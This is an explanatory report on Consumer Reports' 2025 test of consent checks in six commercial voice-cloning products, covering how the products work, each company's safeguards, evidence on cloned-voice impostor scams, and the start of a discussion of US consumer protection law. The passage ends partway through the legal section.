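# Consumer Reports' 2025 test of consent checks in six voice-cloning products

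## What Consumer Reports tested and how

Voice-cloning software produces synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. The result, called a voice clone, will speak any text a user types. On 10 March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests and rates consumer products, published an assessment of six commercial cloning products titled *AI Voice Cloning: Do These 6 Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The products came from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

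Consumer Reports was most concerned about fraud, in which a criminal poses as a relative or a public figure. The first safeguard it looked for was a consent check, a technical step that tests whether the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed to it. Justin Brookman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2025 that four of the six products (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no such step, and that Descript and Resemble AI had at least made misuse harder (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025).

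### How software copies a voice

Early speech synthesisers joined fragments of recorded speech, so each new voice needed a new database of recordings. Neural networks removed that need. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, point to Google's WaveNet of 2016, which generated realistic sound waves directly, and to later systems that could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio. Descript, one of the six companies in the test, now owns Lyrebird, a Canadian startup that in 2017 released fake clips of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton speaking, as Thomas Claburn recalled in *The Register* on the day the assessment came out.

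Before any customer uses the product, a developer trains a text-to-speech model on recordings of many people so that it learns the general patterns of human speech. Cloning a voice then requires only the details specific to that voice, which come from a sample the customer supplies. A component called a speaker encoder converts the sample into a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, which represents what is distinctive about the voice.

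After that, the customer only has to type. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides a text-to-speech system into three parts. The first, text analysis, spells out numbers and abbreviations, converts letters into speech sounds and predicts where the stress will fall. An acoustic model then combines those sounds with the speaker embedding to work out the sentence's acoustic features, which are its rhythm, intonation and timbre (the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note). Many systems represent these features as a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. The last part, the vocoder, turns the features into an audible waveform.

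Products differ in how far they adapt the model to the new speaker. In zero-shot cloning, the model stays unchanged and a short sample of the speaker's voice guides its output. The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training all or part of it further on the speaker's recordings. Fine-tuning with little data is called "few-shot" cloning, which Azzuni and El Saddik limit to five minutes of audio because more is hard to obtain in real life. A stranger may be able to collect even five minutes of audio of a private person who has a few videos on social media.

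The encoder computes the same embedding from a recording whether the speaker uploaded it or a stranger copied it from YouTube. A company that wants to check for consent therefore has to add a separate step, which normally comes when the customer submits the recording.

Voice clones are convincing enough for consent checks to matter. Barrington and colleagues ran listening tests, reviewed by Sun and colleagues, on clones made with a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

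Most uses of voice cloning are harmless, and some are valuable. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, a newsletter guide, lists narration for audiobooks and articles, characters in video games, film dubbing, customer service and corporate training. Audio editors can fix a botched sentence by typing the correct one instead of calling the speaker back. People who have lost the ability to speak can get a voice again. This last use complicates the case for strict consent checks, because these people cannot read a consent statement aloud, and old recordings may be the only samples of their voices.

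### The researchers and their method

Consumer Reports dates from 1936 and has about six million members. It carries no advertising, and besides testing products it campaigns for laws and company practices that favour consumers. Grace Gedye, who wrote the voice-cloning report, is its policy analyst for AI issues and told Claburn that most of her work concerns AI policy in the states. Consumer Reports therefore had a view on what the law should require when it ran the test. This matters little for the findings on whether a product stopped a cloning attempt, since anyone with an account could repeat the attempt, but it matters more for descriptions such as "meaningful" and "basic", which depend on how much protection one thinks a company owes to people who are not its customers.

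Gedye and her fellow researchers chose the six companies because each offered cloning free or at low cost and because together they represented a range of practices for preventing misuse, according to Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports. An NBC News story on the findings, carried by NBC Miami, reported that a custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

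In the main test, the researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio. This simulated a stranger who has found someone's voice online and has no access to the person. When a product produced a clone, the researchers noted what safeguards, if any, they had encountered. Four products had no consent check and required only self-attestation, in which the user declares, usually by ticking a box, that he or she has the right to clone the voice, and the product doesn't verify the declaration.

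The researchers also recorded what each company required at sign-up and what it charged. Four of the six asked for no more than a name, an email address or both. These details affect traceability, the ability to link synthetic audio to the customer who made it, because a payment card identifies a person more reliably than a throwaway email address does. The researchers also read the companies' privacy policies and, in November 2024, sent the companies questions. According to Gradient Flow, these covered the use of customers' data, security and the prevention of unauthorised clones. Not all the companies answered, but several defended their practices. Gedye then drew up recommendations in consultation with computer scientists and specialists in digital media forensics.

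### What happens to the voice data

Consumer Reports found wide differences between the companies' privacy policies. Some companies reserved the right to train their AI models on customers' voice data or to share the data with third parties. Some told Consumer Reports that they protected the data more than their policies required. Such answers offer customers limited reassurance, because the policy sets out what the company may do, and a more protective practice can change without notice. Consumer Reports urged companies to collect as little data as they need, let customers choose to have nothing retained, and not reuse a customer's voice model. Privacy matters more when a product has no consent check, because the voice on file may belong to someone who has never heard of the company.

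Stricter handling of voice data is feasible. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish cloning system, states that the developers never store speaker embeddings and delete uploaded recordings seven days after training.

### How much the design can show

The test's evidence is strongest for its headline finding. One successful attempt is enough to show that a product lacks a barrier, so testing more voices or accounts would have added little. The researchers also got their clones directly, by uploading a recording and ticking a box, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's claims.

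The researchers used the voice of a colleague who had consented. In one respect this does not weaken the result, because the software had no evidence of the agreement and received the same public audio that a scammer would have used. But the researchers' declaration that they had the right to clone the voice was presumably true, so the test could not show whether a company would later catch a false one, for instance by acting on a complaint from the person cloned. The colleague was also not a celebrity or a politician, so the test could not show whether the companies detect and block clones of influential figures, as Consumer Reports recommends.

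Four of the six products lacked a consent check, but this does not establish how common the problem is across the market. By Brookman's account, the researchers looked for products with a range of practices, so the mix of stronger and weaker products partly reflects how they chose. Gradient Flow calls the six a representative sample, but the share of all cloning products without a consent check could be higher or lower than two thirds.

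The test also left out two parts of the field. The first was systems that large developers had held back. Microsoft had decided not to release its VALL-E 2 model publicly, and OpenAI had restricted access to its Voice Engine; Claburn mentioned both for contrast. The second was open-source cloning software, which anyone can run without opening an account with a cloning company. Gedye acknowledged to Claburn that such software complicates matters, but held that it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. His concession matters because consent checks at all six companies would stop casual misusers but only inconvenience determined ones. The test did not measure how many scammers are of each kind.

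The findings also apply only to six websites as they stood around the winter of 2024–25, and a company can add or remove a consent check with a single update. The practice of offering voice cloning without such a check has continued, however. In November 2026, the makers of Alania-2 wrote that they require a live reading and a match with the speaker's voice for their fine-tuned "professional" clones. They do not apply this check to their quicker instant clones, for which they acknowledge that the user's statement of consent is the only safeguard against misuse. Alania-2 was not among the six products tested, and one system cannot establish a trend.

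An outside tester cannot see much of what a company does against abuse, which may include scanning generated audio for phrases typical of scams or closing the accounts of customers who break its terms. On these measures, and on the handling of voice data, the researchers relied partly on what the companies chose to tell them. A company that did not reply may have had nothing to report, or may not have wanted to answer. The evidence on these points is therefore weaker than the evidence on consent, and the four-of-six result does not show that four companies had no safeguards at all.

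The researchers did not measure harm either. They tried to make clones but did not phone anyone with them, and they had no figures on how many of the companies' customers use clones to deceive. The test therefore shows that there is an opportunity for abuse, but not how often people take it. Data on this are scarce everywhere. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* noted that even the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had no specific data on scams of this type.

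The last difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Consumer Reports counted four products without a technical mechanism, while NBC Miami reported that five of the six had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Both counts rest on the same attempts, but they differ over Resemble AI, which required the user to record audio on the spot. The researchers got past this requirement by playing an existing recording aloud from a computer, and NBC counted that as a failure of the safeguard. According to IT Brew, however, the researchers said the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. A check that lets a poor copy through may still protect people if the copy would fool nobody. The researchers would have had to play the clones to listeners who knew the employee's voice to find out.

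## How each product checked for the speaker's consent

The customer may not be the person whose voice is being cloned, so a consent check has to produce evidence about that person. Good evidence would show that the speaker on the recording consented to this clone, and that the consent wasn't taken from something they said years ago in another setting.

*Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, proposes a check in which the speaker reads two sentences directly into a microphone. The first gives consent and names the cloning model. The second is one the speaker has never said before. Requiring a new sentence and a microphone makes it harder to pass off an old recording. Hugging Face acknowledges that the check is "not foolproof", because synthetic speech can also deliver the right words, and suggests that later versions could test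 whether the voice matches the intended speaker's.

A company can simplify consent checks by letting customers clone only their own voices. The customer's request then counts as the speaker's consent, and the company only has to confirm that the customer is the speaker.

### Safeguards that do not test consent

In self-attestation, the customer promises that the speaker has consented. A false promise is a reason to close the customer's account, but the company can't tell from a ticked box whether the speaker consented, because dishonest customers can tick it too.

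Identity verification establishes who the customer is, for example from an official document, but a verified customer can still upload a neighbour's voice without consent. Traceability helps investigators find a culprit after the harm, and may deter people who know they can be traced, but it doesn't establish the speaker's consent either.

Some companies also block famous voices by comparing each sample with a list of protected people, in effect treating everyone on the list as having refused consent. This check can protect a president, but not a grandson whose voice a scammer clones to call his grandmother, because he isn't on any such list.

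In an April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs, Senator Maggie Hassan asked about consent separately from banned users, public figures and watermarks. On consent, she asked whether the company required audio recorded in real time, whether the speaker had to read a unique script, and how the company knew that the audio was authentic (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026).

### What the researchers met in each product

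The table describes the products as they were at the time of the test. The consent steps and prices come from NBC Miami, and the sign-up details come from Claburn.

| Product | Step before cloning | Details needed for an account | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name and email address | Free |
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | More than name and email address | $5 |
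| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name and email address | Free |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name and email address | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording for the first clone | More than name and email address | $1 |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name and email address | Free |

Descript had the strongest consent check of the six but knew almost nothing about its customers. ElevenLabs charged a fee, which normally leaves a record that can help trace a customer, but it took the customer's word that the speaker had consented. Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify neither verified consent nor charged a fee. Claburn reported that PlayHT and Speechify also suggested pranks as a use, which is hard to reconcile with the consent box they asked customers to tick.

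Resemble AI required a live recording to check that the speaker was present, and inferred consent from that. The inference is usually sound, because people rarely make such a recording by accident, but speakers never had to say they agreed to be cloned. Descript required speakers to state their consent in a recording.

Neither Resemble AI's check nor Descript's was secure. The researchers got past Resemble AI's, although the resulting clone was poor. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), Consumer Reports noted that a user could easily defeat Descript's check as well. NBC's reporters, however, called Descript's check "somewhat effective" and thought the consent statement would be difficult to fake without another cloning service.

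That is why NBC's count of five easily bypassed products included Resemble AI but not Descript. Someone who accepted Consumer Reports' view of Descript and applied NBC's standard could count all six. Consumer Reports' figure of four is the most reliable because it covers only products with no mechanism for checking consent, so it does not depend on the attacker's skill or patience.

Hassan's letter cites an earlier review by the investigative outlet Proof, which looked at eight popular cloning platforms in June 2024 and concluded that most made "little or no attempt" to ensure that the people whose voices they cloned had consented.

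### What the companies answered

Speechify was among the companies that did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the *Draft Complaint* (2026) that the Consumer Federation of America, an association of US consumer groups, addressed to regulators. Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify did not immediately respond to press enquiries from Claburn. Resemble AI told NBC News that it recognised the potential for misuse and had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation. This was partly true, because its product required a live recording, but the researchers had just got past that requirement.

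ElevenLabs gave Consumer Reports the fullest answer on record. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* lists the safeguards the company named: customer screening, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, a "voice captcha", and signed metadata, which it was then introducing. Of these, only the voice captcha comes close to checking for the speaker's consent.

Customer screening checks the account holder. ElevenLabs' block on public figures, which it calls "No-Go Voices", grew out of an incident in January 2024, when somebody used ElevenLabs to fake a call from Joe Biden to New Hampshire voters. According to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, the company banned the account responsible and the next month prohibited clones of candidates for US president and UK prime minister. The list has grown since, but it still doesn't cover private people.

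The signed metadata is a tamper-evident record of origin attached to each audio file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The record can show that a clip is synthetic, but a lawful clone and a stolen one would carry the same kind of record. It also doesn't help victims of phone scams, who hear the audio but never receive the file.

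ElevenLabs' voice captcha gives the customer a text to read aloud within a time limit, then compares the reading with the voice samples the customer has submitted, according to a buyer's guide from the software developer Fora Soft, updated in November 2026. A match indicates that the customer is the person on the recordings. The captcha fits the definition of a consent check because it lets people clone only their own voices.

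Consumer Reports probably found no check at ElevenLabs because it tested an "instant" clone, which needs only a short sample and the customer's confirmation that they have the right to use the voice. ElevenLabs requires the voice captcha only for "professional" clones, which involve fine-tuning the model on about half an hour of good audio. The $5 price suggests that Consumer Reports used the instant kind, since professional clones require a more expensive plan. If so, its finding that a stranger could clone a voice without encountering the captcha is consistent with ElevenLabs' statement that it had one.

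ElevenLabs responded again in April 2026, when Hassan wrote to it and three other companies. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, a spokesperson said the company had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on the voices of celebrities and public figures and automated and human reviews to find breaches of its rules. Such reviews may catch a scam in progress, but they look at what customers do with a clone, and a private person's consent matters before the clone exists. Lovo and Speechify did not immediately respond to Axios.

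### The products since March 2025

Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025 and shut down its service for developers on 31 December, and customers lost access to their accounts and clones, according to ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*. ElevenLabs is a competitor and wrote that page to win PlayHT's former customers, but the trade press had also reported the purchase. Biometric Update's *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI* (PlayAI is the company behind PlayHT) suggested that Meta might be less interested in running the product than in absorbing it. The shutdown removed one product without a consent check, but it isn't evidence that the industry has changed its mind about such checks.

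ElevenLabs still offers both instant and professional cloning. Its customer guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, still tells users to "confirm that you have the right and consent" before they create an instant clone. According to Fora Soft, instant cloning was available in November 2026 on a plan costing $6 a month, and professional cloning from $22. The free plan included no cloning. Since 26 October, owners of team accounts have also been able to decide which members may create clones. A business can use this setting to restrict cloning to staff who hold consent records, but the setting doesn't check whether the speaker consented.

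Speechify has had the closest scrutiny since the original test. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate the company, and supported the request with its own test. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint. The testers tried free and paid versions of Speechify's reading app as well as Speechify Studio, its product for making voiceovers. They cloned the voices of a private person and of Joe Biden, who had not licensed his voice to the company, and Speechify did not stop them in either case. They made the Biden clone from a speech and used it to reproduce the message of the New Hampshire call.

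Speechify Studio gave customers who recorded a sample a script to read aloud, which looked much like Descript's consent statement. The testers found that the software did not compare the recording with the script and accepted quite different words. Customers who uploaded a file did not have to read the script. Customers then ticked a box and entered a name, and the software accepted any name. In effect, Speechify Studio still relied on self-attestation sixteen months after Consumer Reports had criticised it.

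Speechify's script did not test consent. The company may have meant it only as a way to get a clean voice sample, which is a common reason for giving people a set text. The Consumer Federation of America argues that customers would take the script for a safeguard.

The testers also entered texts modelled on known scams, and Speechify Studio read them out without a warning, so content filtering did not make up for the missing consent check.

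The complaint is a piece of advocacy, and one of its claims goes further than its evidence. It says fraudsters can use Speechify without leaving any digital trail, because an account requires only an email address. But it also reports that cloning was available only on paid plans, which started at $19 a month, billed yearly. Such a payment would normally leave a trail, though the payer's details could be false. The payment requirement made Speechify harder to use anonymously than in early 2025, when cloning was free.

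Speechify has meanwhile introduced a real consent check in a different product, the cloning service it sells to developers for use in their own software. *Voice cloning ethics* describes the service's original rule, which required every request for a clone to include a consent record with the speaker's full name and email address. Speechify presented this as consent "enforced by design", but a developer could enter both details without the speaker's knowledge, so it was still self-attestation. Under the newer rule in *Voice cloning consent*, the speaker must make a consent recording, which the system compares with the voice sample. The old method still worked when Speechify published the new rule, but the company promised to switch it off at a date to be announced.

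The new rule covers software developers but may not cover customers of Speechify Studio, where the testers made their clones. Speechify evidently can match a consent recording with a voice sample, which makes it harder to argue that adding this check to Studio would be impractical.

The March 2025 test appears to be the latest published evidence on how Descript, Resemble AI and Lovo check for consent, but it is too old to show what checks a new customer would face today.

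### What Consumer Reports asked companies to do

Consumer Reports' recommendations go well beyond consent. Hassan's letter quotes the organization as saying that confirming the speaker's consent and knowing who the customers are is "a bare minimum" for companies. According to Gradient Flow, Consumer Reports suggested that each speaker record a unique statement to confirm consent. A recording made for one clone then can't be reused for another. It also suggested collecting credit card details to identify customers, which a company can do without checking identity documents.

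Consumer Reports also proposes safeguards that apply after a voice is cloned: watermarks on synthetic audio, tools to detect it, and "semantic guardrails" that flag harmful text before the software speaks it. The watermarking advice is now partly law in the EU. As Fora Soft explains, the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. ElevenLabs added a tool for checking its watermark ahead of that deadline.

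Consumer Reports also urged companies to train their models only on the voices of people who had consented, and to maintain sound security, including a way for outsiders to report flaws. A consent check at the time of cloning comes too late for the people whose voices were used to train the model.

The most demanding proposal is supervised cloning, in which company staff oversee the making of each clone. OpenAI, which was not in the test, has taken steps toward this. It limits custom voices made from recordings to eligible customers, who must contact its sales team, and it requires a separate recording in which the speaker gives consent. Supervision makes cloning slower and more expensive, so it would end the sale of instant clones for a few dollars. Some people with a good reason to clone a voice may need those instant, inexpensive clones.

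### A speaker who cannot speak

Suppose a retired teacher has lost his speech to motor neurone disease. He has hours of recorded lessons and wants to clone his old voice so that a tablet can use it to read out what he types. The voice is his and he consents by typing "yes", so a good check should allow the clone.

With self-attestation, a teacher who can no longer speak could clone his voice from recordings of his lessons, but so could anyone else who found them online. He could not provide the live recording that Resemble AI requires, the consent statement that Descript requires or the matched recording that Speechify now requires from developers, so he would need the company to make an exception. He could not pass ElevenLabs' captcha for a professional clone either, and his daughter could not make one for him, because ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's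 voice?* rules this out even when the other person consents. He could still have an instant clone, which would be the most useful product for him even though it protects speakers least.

The teacher can consent by typing, but he has difficulty linking that consent to his voice. When someone reads a statement aloud, the words express agreement and the sound shows whose agreement it is, and software can check both in seconds. If the teacher types his agreement, the company needs other evidence that he is the man in the recordings. Comparing his face in a filmed lesson with his face on a video call would provide strong evidence. The company could therefore accommodate him without replacing its consent check with a tick box.

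Identity verification, which does not establish consent by itself, would then be part of a consent check. This fits the definition, which requires a test of whether the speaker has agreed but does not require speech. Consumer Reports' announcement of the study, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, is similarly open, calling for "a technical mechanism to confirm a speaker's consent". The narrower recommendation of a unique spoken statement suits most customers but would exclude the teacher.

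A person would need to review the evidence before granting him an exception, and that review would have to be at least as strict as the ordinary check. Otherwise, a fraudster with a stolen recording could claim to have lost his voice.

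## What is known about cloned voices in impersonation scams

When it announced the test, Consumer Reports warned that scammers had already used AI-generated voices to pose as relatives in distress, celebrities and politicians. Weak consent checks contribute to such scams only if scammers use voice clones, some of the clones come from commercial products, and a check would have stopped some of those. There is reasonable evidence that scammers use clones, much less about where they get them, and almost none about what a check would prevent.

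### How a family-emergency call works

In an impostor scam, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. In the family-emergency version, often called the grandparent scam, the criminal poses as a relative in trouble. The scam is older than voice cloning. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios that what had changed was the pace of the calls and how believable the voices were.

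To clone a relative's voice, a scammer first needs a sample of it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) lists videos on Instagram and TikTok as sources. The scammer can then type a few lines, such as an apology and a plea for help, and save them as audio in the cloned voice. Because the clip can't answer questions, the victim hears only a few seconds of it before an accomplice takes over, posing as a police officer, a lawyer or a kidnapper. The accomplice presses for quick payment and often for secrecy, so that the victim doesn't check the story with the family. An FTC alert warns of demands for wire transfers, cryptocurrency or gift card numbers, which make the money hard to get back.

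Senator Hassan pointed out in her April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs that software can now convert a caller's speech into another voice during a live conversation (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), so scammers may no longer need the handover.

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and he demanded $20,000, according to WSLS (2026). Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter, panicked, saying she was sorry and scared, until the audio cut off. The man asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak and ordered her out of the house. Over the next five hours, Arshad reports, she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The caller finally sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When Del Mastro couldn't find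 her there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

There is little doubt that the fraud occurred, but it is less certain that the scammers used a cloned voice. Arshad's evidence for a clone is that Del Mastro recognized the voice, and the article mentions no recording or forensic analysis. A terrified parent might also mistake a sobbing actress on the phone for their child.

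Other well-known cases have the same weakness. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate committee in November 2023 that he had nearly wired money after a voice he took for his son's said, in tears, that he was in jail after a car accident. His real son reached him by video call in time. AARP, an American organisation for older people, presents cloning as Schildhorn's belief about what happened. Even a conviction may not establish that a voice was cloned. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, but the newspaper report she quotes attributes the claim about AI to the victims.

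The evidence is better for some frauds against companies. In 2024 a Hong Kong finance worker at Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had used deepfakes.

### What Consumer Reports' members described

In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked the public about impersonation calls, and hundreds of people responded, according to Claburn. That April, Brookman and Gedye (2024) gave the FTC nine accounts from members in *Comments of Consumer Reports*. In eight of them, the caller sounded like a particular relative.

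Barbara, from Indiana, was sceptical when a "sheriff" said he was holding her grandson, until he put the "grandson" on the line for about five words. "It sounded exactly like my Nate," she wrote, adding that Nate has an unusual voice. An anonymous person in New York refused to believe a bank teller's warning because the voice was so convincing. Edward, from Massachusetts, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, paid for a money transfer to free his "nephew". He then reached his brother by phone and got back to the store before the clerk had sent the money.

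None of the nine people described a lasting loss. Most escaped by contacting the family or by noticing a mistake in the story. One mother looked up her daughter's location in an app and saw she was at home. Beth, from New York, thought the voice was exactly her grandson's but hung up because the caller said "Gramma" instead of "Gramma Beth".

In the ninth account, Victoria, from Nebraska, did not really recognise the caller who claimed to be her grandson, but she kept talking because she has four grandsons and can confidently identify only two of them by phone. Scammers can therefore get a conversation going without a cloned voice. Barbara's experience suggests that a familiar voice makes the scam more persuasive, since it almost overcame doubts she had already expressed.

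These accounts show how the calls work and how they affect people, but not how common cloned voices are, because people who had received a striking call had more reason to respond to the appeal than people who had not. The members also could not know how a scammer had produced the voice. In its summary of the filing, Consumer Reports wrote only that fraudsters had "seemingly" mimicked relatives, "potentially" with generative AI.

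### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

If people could easily tell a cloned voice from a real one, testimony that a caller sounded exactly like someone would be strong evidence against cloning. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people can hear the difference. They cloned the recorded voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant tool, using each speaker's answers to only two prompts. They then recruited 604 listeners online and divided them between two experiments.

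In the identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two real clips of one speaker, the figure was 100%. For two different people whose voices a computer had matched for similarity, it was 11%, so listeners were not simply calling every pair a match.

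The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. They did better on longer clips, which helps a scammer who plays only a few words.

The clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners did not know the speakers. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than a stranger does, so she might notice a flaw that the listeners missed. But fear or an unclear call could make flaws harder for her to notice. The experiment did not test which effect is larger. It showed that a cheap commercial product that relied on self-attestation could make clones good enough to pass for the speaker in most comparisons. Cloning has probably improved since then.

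### What the loss figures count

The official loss figures often quoted in discussions of voice cloning cover much broader categories. In 2023 the FTC received 853,935 reports of impostor scams, about a fifth of which involved a loss, for a total of $2.7 billion. In 2025 it received more than a million reports, with losses of $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026).

Many of these scams involved no voice. Fake text messages about unpaid road tolls helped raise reports of government impostors by 40% in 2025. Brookman and Gedye acknowledge that a caller posing as a bank or government employee does not need a particular person's voice. Cloning matters most when the victim knows the person being impersonated. The FTC does not count cloning scams separately, so its dollar totals could rise even if the use of clones did not.

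The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives separate figures for complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, or about 71%. In these scams, criminals may use AI to write thousands of chat messages or to make videos of celebrities. Some of those videos contain cloned voices, but the FBI does not say how many.

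The FBI also reports losses of just over $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the AI total. Actual losses from voice cloning could be higher or lower, because the figure leaves out clones used in investment scams or to impersonate company executives, and the FBI does not state that every distress scam it counted involved a clone. The figures also can't show a trend yet, since the FBI's comparison tables have no AI category for 2023 or 2024.

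Both agencies depend on victims to report scams, and few do. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found that victims had reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Respondents said that 12% of the scams had involved AI or a deepfake. This estimate doesn't depend on official reports, but it covers every use of AI, not just voice cloning, and it relies on what victims noticed. Some will have missed a good clone, and others may have mistaken a human impression for AI. NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* notes that there is little research on how often criminals use AI in audio scams. Claburn presumed that cloning was involved in only a small share of impostor scams, which seems reasonable, but nobody has measured that share.

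### Where scammers get their clones

The clearest case of misuse of a commercial product is the fake Joe Biden call of January 2024. Shortly before the presidential primary in New Hampshire, thousands of voters received an automated call in a clone of Biden's voice telling them not to vote. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 to make the audio. Barrington and colleagues report that Carpenter used ElevenLabs. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, $1 million.

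The case shows that someone could use a leading commercial product to clone a voice without the speaker's consent and deceive people on a large scale. A check that compared Biden's voice with a live reading by the customer would have made it harder for Carpenter to create the clone. But the call was meant to keep people from voting, not to take their money, so it is only indirect evidence about impostor scams.

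This case is also unusual because the public knows which tool was used. The call reached thousands of phones, the voice was famous, and Carpenter told NBC News about his part in it. A family-emergency call usually reaches one person, who has no reason to record it, and the people who made the clone may be abroad.

None of the nine members whose accounts appear in the FTC filing names a tool, and neither does Hassan in describing the New Hampshire convictions and police reports. After telling Del Mastro's story, Arshad turns to the Consumer Reports test and introduces the six products by saying that the tools behind such scams "aren't hard to find". That may be true, but the article doesn't connect any of the six to Del Mastro's case. Some scammers probably use products this cheap, easy and convincing. This is an inference from opportunity, however, and it doesn't show whether commercial products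 supply most scammers' clones or only a few.

### Whether scammers would switch to free software

Even if commercial products supply many of the clones, critics of consent checks can object that scammers would turn to open-source software, where anyone who can edit the code can remove any check. Hassan's letter quotes security researchers who concluded in September 2025 that real-time cloning was "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means".

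The objection is strongest for organised crime. The FBI describes illegal call centres that defraud thousands of people a year. One technician could install the software for an operation of that size, so the extra cost per call would be tiny. Free software could also help scammers get past the consent checks, since a clone made with it might be able to read out a consent statement such as Descript's.

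Gedye replies that American companies are still worth pressing, which makes sense if some people who misuse voice cloning are opportunists. Carpenter made his clone for $150 with an ordinary commercial product, and someone like him may not have the skill or patience to set up software at home. A scammer who does switch to it may lose time or end up with a worse clone.

The effect of adding consent checks depends on what share of scammers' clones come from products without them, and what share of the scammers using those products would give up instead of switching to another tool. Neither share is known. To use invented numbers, if the first were 60% and the second 25%, checks would prevent 15% of the clones. If the first were only 10%, they would prevent 2.5%. Checks could therefore prevent some cloning even though free software exists, but the effect could be small.

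If fewer voices were cloned, losses would not fall by the same proportion. A scammer without a clone can still call and hope to reach a grandparent who, like Victoria, isn't sure of the voice. Romance scammers can also use a stock voice from a company's library, as Hassan warned, and consent checks don't affect stock voices.

### The data that would settle the matter

To find out how often scammers use cloned voices, researchers would need to test recordings of a broad sample of scam calls for synthetic speech. The FTC and FBI could help by asking every victim of an impostor call whether the voice seemed to belong to a specific person they knew. The answers would not prove cloning, but they would separate the cases where it could matter from scams such as fake toll texts and calls from people posing as bank employees.

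Cloning companies could check such recordings for their watermarks and against their records of generated audio to see which clones were theirs. Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected before and after the clone was made, and whether police could verify that audio came from its products. Counts of bans and detected attempts would give a minimum, because they leave out misuse that a company never notices.

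The effect of a consent check is the hardest thing to measure. Investigators would have their best chance if a large company added one on a known date, because they could compare the clones found in scam calls before and after. If that company's clones disappeared and clones from other sources rose by the same number, the critics would be right that scammers switch tools. If the total fell, the drop would be a first estimate of how many scammers a check stops.

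## Whether weak consent checks break consumer protection law

Consumer Reports argued that companies selling voice cloning with minimal safeguards may already be breaking the law. Its argument rests mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

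Gedye told Claburn there was "a good argument" that some of the companies were violating Section 5 and various state laws. Brookman explained the reasoning in his Senate testimony. He objected mainly to companies selling cloning tools without reasonable precautions, which they could fix by adding such precautions. He also questioned whether these tools should be sold to the general public.

### Who causes the injury

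Cloning companies do not phone anyone's grandmother. A company can fairly object that the scammer, and not the software, took the victim's money.

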